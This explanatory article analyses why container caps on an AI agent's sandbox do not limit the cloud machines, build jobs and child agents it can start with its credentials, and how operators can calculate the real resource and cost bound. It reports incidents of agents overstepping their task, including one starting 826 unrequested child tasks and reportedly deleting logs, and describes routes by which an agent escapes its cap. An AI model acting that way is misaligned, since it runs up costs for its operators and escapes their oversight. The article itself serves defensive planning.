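# Sandbox resource limits and the cloud resources an AI agent can create

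## What a sandbox limits and what a credential permits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a shell command or calling a web service, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Operators often run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer. *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent, describes isolation as limiting what a session can read, write and reach on the network. Most sandboxes also have a sandbox cap, a limit on the processor time, memory, processes or disk that the agent's own container may use.

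Many agents also work with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers, storage and databases. An agent that deploys a website or runs a large batch of tests may need to create some of these resources, so its operator gives it a credential. Whatever the agent then creates runs in the provider's data centres, so it does not count towards the sandbox cap. How much the agent can use in total depends on what the credential permits and on the provider's limits on the customer's account.

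### How Linux caps a container

A container is a set of processes that share the Linux kernel of the host computer but have their own view of its files and network. The kernel limits their use of the host's resources through control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that these groups form a tree and that every process belongs to exactly one of them. When a process starts another, the new one joins the same group, so an agent can't exceed its limits by launching helper programs. A group inside a capped group can have a tighter limit than its parent but can't have a looser one.

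Each limit is a value in a small file. For processor time the file is `cpu.max`, which holds a maximum and a period, both in microseconds. In each period the group's processes may together run for no longer than the maximum, so

processors available = maximum ÷ period.

With a maximum of 200,000 and a period of 100,000, the group gets the equivalent of two processors running all the time; with a maximum of 50,000, it gets half of one. Once the processes use up their allowance, the kernel pauses them until the next period begins, which slows the work but does not make it fail.

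Memory is harder to ration because a program cannot wait for a new allowance. When a group's memory usage reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to free some of that memory, such as cached file data. If usage does not fall, the kernel invokes the out-of-memory killer, which ends processes in the group. Memory usage includes kernel data structures and network connection buffers as well as the programs' own memory.

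A third file, `pids.max`, limits the number of processes. At the limit, the kernel blocks new processes and returns an error to the program that tried to start one. Heo's reason for a separate limit is that a fork bomb, a program that copies itself endlessly, is likely to use up the available processes before it reaches the memory limit.

Control groups can also limit how fast a container reads from and writes to each disk. They do not limit how much it stores there, so disk space needs a separate limit, such as one in the container software's storage settings.

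### A typical configuration

OpenSandbox is server software that creates and deletes containers of this kind on request. Its example request specifies a Python container with `500m` (500 thousandths) of a processor and 512 MiB of memory, to expire after 3,600 seconds. The sample server settings add a limit of 512 processes. The equivalent control-group settings are a processor maximum of 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000, a memory limit of 536,870,912 bytes and a process limit of 512. The OpenSandbox server, not the kernel, removes the container when the hour is up.

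Coding agents usually get more resources. NVIDIA's *OpenSandbox Best Practices*, which draws on experience with thousands of simultaneous sandboxes, recommends 4 processors, 16 GiB of memory and 30 GiB of disk. Qoder, a coding-agent service, has similar defaults. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts agents in AgentCore Runtime, which gives each session its own small virtual machine instead of a container. *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the virtual machine's size.

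| Sandbox | Processors | Memory | Disk | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSandbox, example request | 0.5 | 512 MiB | not set | 1 hour per sandbox |
| NVIDIA, coding agents | 4 | 16 GiB | 30 GiB | 2 minutes per shell command |
| Qoder, default | 4 | 8 GB | 25 GB | 30 minutes per turn |
| AWS, AgentCore session | 2 | 8 GB | 1 GB | 8 hours per session |

Agents run into these caps in practice. NVIDIA reports a median memory use of about 1 to 2 GB per sandbox, with peaks of 7 to 16 GB during builds and tests. On many clusters, a program that checks its processor count gets the host's figure, often 128 to 192, even when the sandbox may use only four. Test runners that start one worker per processor then launch more than a hundred, which fill the memory and get the whole sandbox killed. But most out-of-memory kills on coding benchmarks come from runaway code that the agents wrote.

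None of the limits in the table restricts network access. OpenSandbox filters outbound traffic only if the request that creates the sandbox includes a network policy, and NVIDIA warns that without one the agent has unrestricted access to the internet. Even with a policy, the simpler of the two filtering modes blocks only domain name lookups, so a program that already has an IP address can bypass it. A container with half a processor can therefore reach a cloud provider as easily as a large server can, unless the operator has blocked that traffic.

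### How a cloud provider starts a machine

A provisioning call is a request that a program sends to a cloud provider's interface to create, enlarge or start a resource outside the sandbox. AWS's *RunInstances* documents a common one, which starts virtual machines on EC2, the company's machine-rental service. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that runs on all or part of a physical server.

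The request is an ordinary web request. It contains the name of the action, an identifier for the disk image the machine will start from, a machine type that sets the number of processors and the amount of memory, and a minimum and maximum number of machines. The caller signs the request with its credential.

AWS uses the signature to identify the caller, then checks the action against the policies that apply to the caller. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. An explicit denial overrides any permission. If the policies do not allow the call, AWS returns the error `UnauthorizedOperation` and starts nothing. An agent can test whether it has permission, without starting or paying for a machine, by setting the `DryRun` option.

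The policy check determines whether the identity may start machines of this kind. The number requested also cannot exceed the account's quota for that machine type in that region, which is one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its data centres. Requests can be large, and AWS suggests splitting a request for 500 machines into five requests for 100 to speed up launches.

If the call passes, AWS allocates capacity on its own hardware and starts the machine. The response contains the machine's identifier, its state (at first "pending") and the number of the account that owns and pays for it. The request can include a script for the machine to run when it starts, so the agent can give it work without logging in. When a call creates a database, a cluster of machines or a batch job, the provider likewise authenticates the caller, checks its permissions and does the work on its own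 equipment.

### The forms in which agents hold credentials

A held credential is a key, token or attached identity that lets the agent make authorized calls, whether or not it can read the secret itself. The simplest is a static key, a string that the operator puts in a file or environment variable and that works until someone revokes it. Any program that can read the string can copy it and use it elsewhere. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* advises against writing tokens into production code because they then end up in source repositories and in every deployed copy.

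On AWS, a program can ask the Security Token Service for temporary credentials to a role, which is a named set of permissions. AWS explains on its security blog that the request can include a session policy, which restricts the credentials to fewer permissions than the role allows. The credentials expire automatically, which limits how long a thief or a confused agent can use them, but expiry does not stop a machine that the agent has already started with them.

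Some agents have no credentials stored in files because the provider attaches an identity to the machine they run on. In AgentCore Runtime, the operator chooses an "execution role" for the agent, and a metadata service inside the session's virtual machine provides that role's credentials. AWS warns that any code running there can obtain them. This weakens the narrowing just described, because a session policy does not constrain an agent that can still fetch the role's broader credentials from the metadata service.

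The operator can also keep the credential outside the sandbox, as Anthropic suggests for high-security deployments of its coding agent. In a common version, the agent sends its request without a credential to a proxy, an intermediary server, which adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent never sees the credential, so it cannot leak or copy it. But if the proxy forwards a request to start a machine, the machine starts just as it would have if the agent had held the credential. Resource use therefore depends less on keeping the credential secret than on which requests succeed.

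### Quotas, budget alerts and spend caps

A quota limits how much of a resource may exist or be in use at once, or per unit of time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* defines service quotas as the maximum number of resources or operations for an account. A quota applies to the number of things such as machines, virtual processors or requests per second, regardless of their price. AgentCore Runtime, for example, has a default quota of 5,000 active sessions per account in each of two US regions and 2,500 in other regions. An account with 5,000 sessions in one region could keep 10,000 processors busy there, with each session using its maximum of two. Providers apply quotas at several levels, including the account, project and region, and will raise many of them on request.

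With a budget alert, the operator sets a spending amount, and the provider sends a notice when charges pass some share of it. The alert does not shut anything down, so the machines keep running if nobody reads the notice.

A spend cap also tracks spending, but it stops further use at the limit. Google Cloud's version entered preview on 27 July 2026, according to its release notes (Google Cloud, 2026). According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the cap applies to one service in one project for one calendar month. It counts estimated costs at list prices, before discounts and credits. When the estimate exceeds the set amount, Google Cloud pauses new use of that service, but spending can overshoot because the cost data arrives with some delay.

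The preview covers four services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. It does not cover Google Cloud's virtual-machine service. When a cap is triggered, persistent resources that are already running, such as compute and storage, stay active and continue to cost money.

### A small sandbox and a large machine

Suppose an agent runs in an AgentCore session with 2 virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. Its job includes setting up test servers, so the operator has given its execution role permission to start virtual machines. The agent's code fetches the role's credentials from the metadata service, signs a request and sends it.

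An agent could use one of the sample requests that AWS publishes, which asks for a single `m6id.12xlarge` machine with 48 virtual processors and a 100 GB disk that remains after the machine is deleted. The request is fewer than 700 characters long, excluding the signature. Most of it describes disks, and a version without the disk settings needs about 120 characters.

Sending the request for the new machine uses a moment of the session's processor time and a little memory, far below any of its limits. The agent then has 50 processors, two in the session and 48 in the new machine. At full load, the session could use 16 processor-hours over its full eight hours. The new machine can use as much in 20 minutes, and it does not stop when the session ends.

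## Why container limits miss work done on other machines

The agent in that example gained 48 processors while staying within its own limit of two. The argument that any sandbox cap can be bypassed like this has three premises:

1. A sandbox cap counts only the processes in the sandbox's own control group.
2. A provisioning call makes machines outside that group do the work.
3. The provider charges that work to the customer's account.

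If all three premises hold, the sandbox cap does not limit the work. The premise about charging matters because a provider, rather than the kernel, could in principle deduct a new machine's processor time from the allowance of the sandbox that requested it. Instead, the provider adds the machine to the account's total, and one account may serve a whole company.

### What the cap counts

Coding agents do most of their local work with tools such as compilers and test runners. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes how the agent's software runs each tool as a subprocess inside the container. The container's limits therefore apply even to a compiler that needs gigabytes of memory.

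More elaborate controls cover the same processes. *TideSand* (2026), a paper about running many sandboxes on one host, describes a version of AgentCgroup's controller that adjusts the memory limit at each tool call. File tools and light shell commands get 256 MiB on top of what the sandbox already uses, and package downloads get 1 GiB. Other calls can use up to the sandbox's full limit. When the host runs short of memory, the controller restricts memory for the sandboxes doing light work and freezes any that stay over their allowance for three seconds.

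A command that asks a cloud provider for a hundred machines goes through the same classification. Its class affects only the memory and processor time the command gets on the host. If the controller then froze the sandbox, or the kernel killed every process in it, the hundred machines would keep running.

### When the argument fails

If a sandbox has no network connection and the agent has no other way to get a request out, the agent can't send a provisioning call, so the sandbox's cap does limit what it can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each component's network access and giving it no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. One of its examples is IronClaw, agent software that runs tools in a restricted environment and lets them contact only the web addresses on a list. The restriction covers tools that IronClaw runs directly,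 but not those it reaches through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents. An MCP server running outside the sandbox with its own network access could forward a provisioning call from a sandbox that has none. And if the agent's job is to deploy software on a cloud provider, the list has to include the provider's address.

The argument also fails if the agent has no credential, but removing the key from the sandbox may not be enough to ensure this. As the previous section explained, a proxy can add a credential to the agent's requests, and a metadata service can supply one to any code that requests it. So the operator needs to check whether any request the agent can cause will succeed, including requests other programs make for it.

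A third objection is that a small sandbox sends calls too slowly to matter. If it can send *n* calls and each can start at most *w* units of work, then

remote work ≤ *n* × *w*.

The sandbox cap limits how many requests an agent can send, since signing and sending each one takes some processor time. This also limits the work done on other machines if each request causes a small, fixed amount of work, as with a service that looks up one stored record per request. It doesn't effectively limit that work when the agent can create machines, because a single request can start a large machine that runs until someone stops it. Suppose an agent sends one request an hour, each for a machine with 48 processors, and nobody stops any of them. After a day it has 24 machines, which could have done 14,400 processor-hours of work, compared with 48 for a sandbox with two processors.

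An agent can run up a large bill with only a few calls. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent started five machines and the bill came to $6,531 in 24 hours. Many small calls can also add up. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, in which an agent reconciling a company's accounts hit a corrupted record and repeatedly tried to fix it. The agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. That is a little over four calls a second, and even a container limited to half a processor should be able to send requests at that rate.

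### Charging work to the wrong party

Operating-system designers met a version of this problem on single computers. In *Resource Containers*, Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) wanted to let web servers control how much of the machine each client's requests used. They found that operating systems of the time used the process as both the protection domain, the unit to which the system grants permissions, and the resource principal, the unit it charges for processor time and memory.

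One process can serve both purposes if it does a single task and does all of it itself. Web server processes met neither condition. One process might handle thousands of connections, and the system did not record how much each one used. A single request could also involve several processes, because servers handed requests for pages such as search results to separate helper programs. Much of the work also took place inside the kernel. When a network packet arrived, most systems interrupted the running program to handle it, then counted the time against that "unlucky process" or against no process at all.

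Banga and colleagues' solution was the resource container, an accounting object that is separate from any process and different from the kind of container an agent runs in. The server creates one for each connection and signals to the kernel which connection it is working on at any moment. The kernel counts the processor time against that connection's container, including time spent in the kernel itself. When the server hands a request to a helper program, it passes the container along, so the helper's work counts against the same connection. Resource containers form a tree, and a limit on a parent covers all of its children together.

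The researchers tested this with helper programs that each used about two seconds of processor time per request. On the unmodified system, four such requests at once left the main server with 40% of the processor, and its output of ordinary pages fell to 44% of the maximum. The researchers then put all the helpers under one parent container, limited to 30% of the processor in one test and 10% in another. The kernel enforced both limits almost exactly, and the output of ordinary pages stayed nearly constant as the number of helper requests rose from one to five. The extra accounting took little time. Creating a resource container took 2.36 microseconds, compared with 338 for serving a small page.

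In a cloud account, the protection domain and resource principal are already separate, since AWS grants permissions to the agent's role and charges the account. But there is no step like passing the container along to connect a new machine to the sandbox that requested it. If the agent uses up the account's quota, the next request to fail may come from another team, which, like the interrupted process, bears the consequences of work it didn't request.

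The resource container worked because one kernel ran both the server and its helpers. An agent's sandbox and the provider's machines run under separate kernels, so the provider would have to do the accounting. It has the information it needs because the signature on each request identifies the caller.

Another experiment by Banga and colleagues shows that a server can limit the effect of callers on other machines once it identifies them. Malicious clients flooded the server with bogus connection requests, and at about 10,000 a second it stopped serving real ones. When the researchers had it assign the attackers' addresses to a low-priority container, the server kept about 73% of its maximum output, even at 70,000 bogus requests a second. Similarly, a cloud provider or a broker that makes the calls for the agent could keep a separate count for each caller.

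The agent must not be able to change how its work is counted. In the 1999 design, a process could move a resource container to a different parent or to none, and the paper did not settle who may do so. An agent that could relabel its machines in the provider's records could charge their cost to someone else.

### Making a program hold the right to allocate

The KeyKOS operating system let a program use processor time or storage only if the program held a right to it. Work on the system began in 1975 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, 1992) lists more accurate accounting than any then available as one of the system's three original requirements.

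A KeyKOS program can do only what its keys allow. A key, which most other systems call a capability, identifies one object and carries the authority to use it. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) explains that a program needs a key to a meter to run. The meter contains a counter of the processor time remaining. Each meter has a key to a higher one, in a chain that ends at a meter built into the kernel. As the program runs, the time it uses is subtracted from every meter in the chain. When a counter reaches zero, the kernel suspends the program and calls the meter's keeper, another program that can add more time or leave the first one stopped.

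Space banks control storage in a similar way. A program that holds a key to a bank can get pages of storage from it. A bank can have smaller banks under it, each with its own limit, and it can take back every page it has allocated. In an example from Bomberger and colleagues, a department that has paid for a megabyte gets a key to a bank containing 256 pages of 4 kilobytes each.

Limits at one level can add up to more than the limit above them. Schnabel asked about this on a mailing list in *Questions about KeyKOS* (2019), and the computer scientist Mark Miller replied that a meter could have a larger allowance than the meter above it. Every unit of time counted against both, so the program stopped when either ran out. A cloud customer could use the same method to give each of ten agents a generous allowance while setting a combined limit lower than the sum of those allowances.

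The seL4 kernel applies the idea to memory, including memory that a program uses indirectly. A kernel typically needs its own memory for each service it provides, such as for the tables that record where a program's data is. A program can therefore use more memory than it appears to by requesting services. *Kernel Design for Isolation and Assurance of Physical Memory* (Elkaduwe, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2008) describes a design that prevents this. When seL4 starts, it sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the rest to the first program as capabilities to "untyped memory", meaning blocks with no assigned use. A program that needs a new thread or another kernel object must supply part of a block for it. The objects must fit inside the block and cannot overlap.

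The blocks a program holds therefore determine exactly how much memory it can use, including the memory the kernel uses on its behalf. Whoever holds the original block can delete everything made from it and reuse the memory. The designers used a proof checker to prove that groups of programs can never take each other's memory, as long as the capabilities they start with meet certain conditions.

Unlike memory, a role's permission to start cloud machines is not used up, so the role still has all of it after each call. The machines it starts do use up the account's quota, which every role in the account shares.

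Some features of these systems don't carry over. Miller knew of no attempt to join several KeyKOS computers into one system of keys. Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on KeyKOS's successor EROS, wrote in a thread started by Shah (2026), *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS*, that even on a single computer, meters didn't guarantee when a program would run and became fragile with more than one processor. Those are serious faults in a scheduler, but they matter less for machines rented by the hour, where the main concern is the total.

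seL4 later got a different mechanism for processor time. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, describe a capability that entitles a program to run for a budget *C* in each period *T*, so its largest share of a processor is *C* ÷ *T*. Linux's `cpu.max` uses the same ratio. The new part is what happens when a program asks a server, here meaning another program on the same computer, to do something for it. A "passive" server has no budget and runs on the caller's. An "active" server has its own, so from the caller's point of view it runs "for free". KeyKOS services were active in this sense, since Miller says that a program ran on its own meter even when another program had called it. Cloud services are active too, as far as the sandbox cap is concerned.

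### Four hard cases

Container limits miss work done on another machine even if the agent didn't create that machine. For example, when an agent queries a data warehouse (a database for analysing large amounts of data), the sandbox only sends a few lines of text and waits, while the warehouse may use hundreds of processors. A review of the agent's permissions to create cloud resources would also miss this work, because the query creates no machine.

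In a fixed-size warehouse, the agent can't use more than the warehouse's capacity, but it can slow down everyone else's queries. If the warehouse grows with demand, only a limit on the query or on the user will cap the agent's use. Reumann, Mehra and colleagues worked on the fixed-size problem in 2000. Their system gave each service on a computer its own resource budget and reduced interference between services that shared a database.

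An agent may have permission to add code to a shared repository but no cloud credential. Many teams have a build service that responds to each change by starting a job on a machine rented with the service's own credential. Submitting a change takes the agent about a second of processor time, but the job may run for an hour. If the service tests each change on ten different systems, the total is ten hours of machine time.

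An agent with no cloud credential can still get around the sandbox's cap if it has a repository credential, because submitting a change starts a build job on another machine. Banga and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in 1999, when a web server handed work to a helper program. They had the server pass along the connection's resource container. A build service could do something similar by charging each job to an allowance for whoever submitted the change.

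Container limits can also miss work done on the same computer. Some operators let an agent use the host's container engine, the program that starts and stops containers, for instance to run a test database. When the agent requests a container, the engine starts it next to the agent's own, typically in a separate control group. This sibling container runs on the same computer and no cloud provider charges for it, but the agent's cap still doesn't cover it, because a cap applies only to work inside its own control group.

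This case is the easiest to fix because one kernel runs both containers. The operator can put them in a parent group with its own cap, and the kernel will then limit their total resource use. Access to the engine can also break the isolation, because the agent can usually request a container with access to the host's files unless the operator restricts its requests.

An agent can also give work to a second agent hosted by a provider. The second agent has its own sandbox and cap, and its model runs on the provider's processors. Every sandbox can stay within its cap while the number of sandboxes grows. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that on 10 July 2026 an OpenAI Codex coding agent started 826 child tasks from a single prompt. The tasks used an estimated $78,000 worth of model processing before anyone noticed.

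KeyKOS-style meters would not have charged this work to the first agent unless someone had placed all the agents' meters under a common one. If the second agent worked like an seL4 passive server, it would run on the first agent's budget, and so would any agent it called. The equivalent for hosted agents is a single allowance that an agent shares with every agent it starts. If the second agent has a cloud credential, the allowance also has to cover the machines that agent creates.

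### How this differs from escape, escalation and the confused deputy

In a sandbox escape, a program breaks out of its isolation, for example through a kernel bug, and can then act on the host. An agent can send a provisioning call without escaping. Its processes stay in the container and still can't read the host's files. Stronger isolation makes escapes harder, but the sandbox's limits still don't count work done on other machines. The agent with the 48 extra processors was already in a virtual machine, which usually isolates a program better than a container does.

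Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody granted. The agents in the warehouse and build examples use only permissions that their operators gave them, so an auditor who compared their calls with the policy would find no violation. The results could still be unwanted. Cross calls the 826 child tasks unauthorized because the user had asked only for a check of a user interface, but nothing in the system stopped the agent from starting them.

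The confused deputy is the closest of the three. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, but no way to indicate which applied to which file. Hardy's solution is for the user to supply a capability to the output file instead of a name. The compiler then writes the debugging output with the user's authority and the statistics with its own.

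That would not help with an agent that starts too many machines, because the agent's own authority allows it to start each one. The build job is closer to Hardy's story, since the build service uses its credential on the agent's behalf. But the operator set up the build service to do that, whereas nobody intended the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

An agent can have both problems at once. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will produce many confused deputies, programs tricked into using their authority for someone else. For example, instructions on a web page might lead an agent to start machines for a stranger. If the agent's software kept the stranger's authority separate from the user's, as Hardy proposed, those requests would fail. But when the user has asked for the machines, every request passes that check, and how many the agent can start still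 depends on the account's quota.

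## The effective resource boundary, defined and calculated

An agent's effective resource boundary is the maximum amount of each resource it can use, through any sequence of permitted calls, before someone stops it. For an agent that can start machines, this boundary is usually the sum of several quotas, and the sandbox's two or four processors add little to the total.

In symbols, let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the amount of a resource in use at time *t* if the agent makes the sequence of calls *s*. If everything the agent started has stopped by time *T*, the boundary for that resource is

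*B* = the largest value of *u*(*s*, *t*), over all permitted sequences *s* and all times *t* up to *T*.

Each resource has its own boundary, because a limit on processors may not limit storage or network traffic. An agent may not be able to reach all the boundaries at once. For example, if two types of machine count towards one quota, the agent can create the maximum number of either type, but not of both at the same time. A list of boundaries can therefore overstate, but not understate, what an agent could use in total.

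The definition covers whole sequences of calls because calls that look harmless individually can add up. The AWS sample request described earlier starts a 48-processor machine with a 100 GB disk that remains after the machine is deleted. Suppose an agent deletes the previous machine and starts a new one every ten minutes. It never uses more than 48 processors at once, so a quota of 48 would never block it. After a day it has 144 disks totaling 14,400 GB, and the operator is paying for all of them.

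A permitted call is any call the agent can cause to succeed, including one that a proxy or build service makes for it.

### Finding the limits

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every provisioning call that the agent can cause to succeed, in every account and region where its credential works.
2. For each resource, find the tightest limit that counts everything the agent creates.
3. Add the calls that the created resources can make, and repeat until the list stops growing.
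4. Estimate how many hours could pass before everything has stopped.

The list should contain calls to the provider's interface rather than the tools the agent uses. Cloud customers work through programming libraries, command-line tools, web pages and "infrastructure as code" (files that describe the resources the customer wants). *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that all of these end in the same provider calls, much as every program on a computer makes system calls. Removing the command-line tool from a sandbox therefore doesn't shorten the list if the agent can still write a short program that makes the same calls.

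The list also has to include regions that the operator has never used. An unused region matters more to the boundary than a busy one, because its whole quota is available to the agent. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes a program that checks quotas in every account and region where a company runs something. That suits its purpose of warning about quotas that are about to run out, but it leaves out the unused regions.

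Many settings that look like limits don't count everything the agent creates. A maximum of 100 machines per request doesn't limit the number of requests. A rule that allows only small machines doesn't limit their number either, and 128 machines with two processors each use as much of a 256-processor quota as a few large ones do. A size rule alone therefore doesn't support the claim that InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* quotes from the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt: "An agent that can only launch small instances caps its own damage." Schmidt also recommends blocking expensive machine families, which does lower the boundary if those families cost more per processor or have their own quota, as machines with graphics processors usually do.

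Other limits are accidental. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a subnet, a section of a private network with a fixed number of addresses. An agent that has to place its machines in a subnet with 50 free addresses can have at most 50 machines there. This limit holds only if the agent can't create another subnet.

An agent may also be able to raise a limit. The program that DevToCash describes can ask AWS for a higher quota, but only after a person approves the request and only up to a fixed maximum. The calculation for such an agent should use that maximum instead of the current quota. If the agent can send these requests without approval, the limit is whatever AWS will grant.

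Machines belonging to other users of the account count towards the same quota as the agent's. Counting the full quota is still safer than subtracting those machines, because a team may shut its machines down at night, and an agent with permission to delete them could make room for its own.

Created resources can extend the list of calls in two ways. A new machine may have an identity with permissions the agent lacks, so everything that identity can do goes on the list. Some resources also create others automatically. With a scaling group, for example, the provider starts more machines when demand rises. The group's maximum size is a valid limit only if the agent can neither change it nor create a second group. The list eventually stops growing because a provider offers a finite number of actions.

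### An example with 768 processors

Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox with a cap of two processors, and its credential allows it to start machines in three regions. The account has a quota of 256 virtual processors in each region, and the agent can't raise it. No other call on the list gives it processors. The boundary is then

256 × 3 = 768 processors,

or 384 times the sandbox cap.

The same quotas limit memory indirectly. Every AWS M8g machine has 4 GiB of memory per processor, so if the agent can start only those, its memory boundary is 3,072 GiB. If the policy also allows machines with 8 GiB per processor, the boundary doubles. The operator should calculate the boundary from the highest ratio among the permitted types, regardless of which type the agent normally picks.

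The figure of 768 is also correct only if the quota covers every kind of machine the agent can request. AWS has a separate quota for Spot machines, which it rents from spare capacity at a discount and can take back at short notice. If the agent can request these too, and the Spot quota is also 256 processors per region, the boundary is 1,536 processors.

### From resources to money

An upper bound on what the agent can cost its operator is

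loss ≤ *F* + *R* × *T*,

where *F* is the total of the one-off purchases the agent can make, *R* is the highest hourly charge that the limits allow, and *T* is the number of hours until everything has stopped. The bound holds because the charge in any hour can't exceed *R*, so over *T* hours the charges can't add up to more than *R* × *T*. The real loss will be lower if the agent takes a while to reach its limits or the provider runs out of machines.

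To find *R*, the operator multiplies each limit by its price and adds the results:

*R* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …

Each *q* is the maximum amount of one item that the agent can use in an hour, and *p* is that item's price per unit. In the example, the only item is processors. At $0.045 per processor-hour, 768 processors cost $34.56 an hour, or $829.44 a day.

The calculation should use the highest price the agent could choose. Vantage's *m8gd.12xlarge*, a page on a price-comparison site, lists a 48-processor machine with local disks at $2.76768 an hour, or about $0.058 per processor. If the agent can pick that type, the daily maximum rises to $1,062.79 with the same quotas. The number of regions affects the maximum more, as the table shows.

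| Version of the example | Processors | Most per hour | Most per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three regions, $0.045 per processor-hour | 768 | $34.56 | $829.44 |
| Three regions, dearer machines | 768 | $44.28 | $1,062.79 |
| One region, $0.045 | 256 | $11.52 | $276.48 |
| Twenty regions, $0.045 | 5,120 | $230.40 | $5,529.60 |

*F* is zero for most agents, but a single permission can make it larger than everything else. A Savings Plan is a promise to pay AWS a fixed amount per hour for one or three years in return for lower prices. DevToCash's *Build a Savings Plans Coverage Agent* (2026) mentions a commitment of $18 an hour, which comes to $157,680 over one year and $473,040 over three. AWS bills this hourly, but deleting machines doesn't reduce it, so the whole amount belongs in *F*. The agent in the example would have to run all 768 processors for about 190 days to spend as much as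 the one-year plan.

DevToCash's own agent only calculates how large a commitment should be, and a person makes the purchase. An operator who also leaves these purchases to a person can usually set *F* to zero, since few agents need to buy anything that lasts for a year.

The bound is far higher than likely use and is not a forecast, since an agent that sets up test servers will rarely try to fill every quota in three regions. But expected costs have been a poor guide to what credentials allow. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that built a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, and expected a bill of less than $100. Attackers took the access keys from one of its machines and ran up $14,000 in a day, using permissions the keys had from the start.

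### Items without a useful limit

If the agent can buy even one item in unlimited amounts, one term of the sum for *R* is unlimited, and so is *R*. The limits on the other items then do not cap the total bill.

The simplest case is an agent that can start machines in an account with no quota on their number. The previous section's agent started one 48-processor machine every hour and stopped none. At $0.045 per processor-hour, its machines cost $648 in the first day and $2,540 over two days. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the cost, because each new machine adds to the ones already running. With a quota, the number of machines stops growing when the quota is full, and after that each day costs the same.

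Outbound network traffic is easier to overlook. In *1 Gbps, fully saturated, is 324,000 Gbytes per month*, apenwarr (2013) calculated that an AWS machine sending data at 1 Gbps all month would cost $22,373.57 in traffic charges, while the machine itself cost $14.64. The prices are old, but a gap of about 1,500 to one shows that a limit on processors can be a poor guide to the size of a bill.

Each machine's network speed limits how much traffic it can send, but that limit is too high to prevent a large bill. According to AWS's specifications, an `m8g.12xlarge` has 48 processors and 22.5 Gbps of bandwidth, while the smallest M8g machine has one processor and up to 12.5 Gbps. A quota of 256 processors allows five of the large machines, with a total of 112.5 Gbps, or 256 of the small ones, with up to 3,200 Gbps. The small machines can't sustain their top speed for long, but even at a tenth of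 it they would send 144,000 GB in an hour. At apenwarr's average of about 7 cents per gigabyte, that comes to roughly $10,000. An operator who allows only small machines, hoping to limit the damage, may therefore raise the largest possible traffic bill.

Providers also charge for individual requests, and the agent needn't be the one sending them. In *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, Willison (2024) describes a storage bucket, a named place for files on AWS, created by Maciej Pocwierz. Some widely used software already used the same name as a placeholder, and copies of that software sent the bucket 100 million upload requests in one day. At $5 per million, those requests cost $500, even though the bucket was empty. AWS at the time charged the same for requests it rejected, though it refunded this bill. An agent could create such a bucket with one call, and limiting its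 later calls would not have reduced the charge.

Calls to AI models also use none of the customer's processor quota. The $14,000 bill in the Bedrock case was almost 17 times the daily cost of all 768 processors in the example. InfoQ notes that the stolen keys gave full access to Bedrock and that AWS had enabled every model by default since 2025. The application needed only Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

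A quota on the rate of use can make such an item finite. Suppose an account can generate at most 1 million tokens (pieces of words) per minute from a model that costs $15 per million. It can spend at most $15 a minute, or $900 an hour, on that model. That figure can go into *R*, and seeing it next to $34.56 for processors may persuade an operator to remove the permission.

### When the charges end

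*T* runs until the last resource stops, which can be long after the agent stops. Rented machines keep running after the sandbox session ends, and the provider charges for them until it receives a request to stop them or they shut themselves down.

Suppose the agent in the example fills its quotas at the start of an eight-hour session that ends at 5 p.m. on a Friday. Nobody looks at the account until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. By then, the machines have run for 72 hours and cost $2,488.32, of which $276.48 built up while the agent existed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which an agent exceeds a budget and the excess becomes visible only after it has cost a lot.

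Ending the session can slow the clean-up, because the agent's notes on what it created may be in files that are lost when the session ends. Revoking the credential blocks new calls, but it also prevents the agent from deleting its own machines, so someone else has to find and delete them.

Stopping a machine once may not be enough either. A scaling group keeps a set number of machines running, so it replaces any that someone deletes. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with two agents, one meant to destroy a machine permanently and the other meant to destroy and recreate it. If the first agent acts first, the second finds the machine gone and creates a new one, so the charges continue even though the first agent did what its user asked. *T* ends only when nothing remains that can start the resources again.

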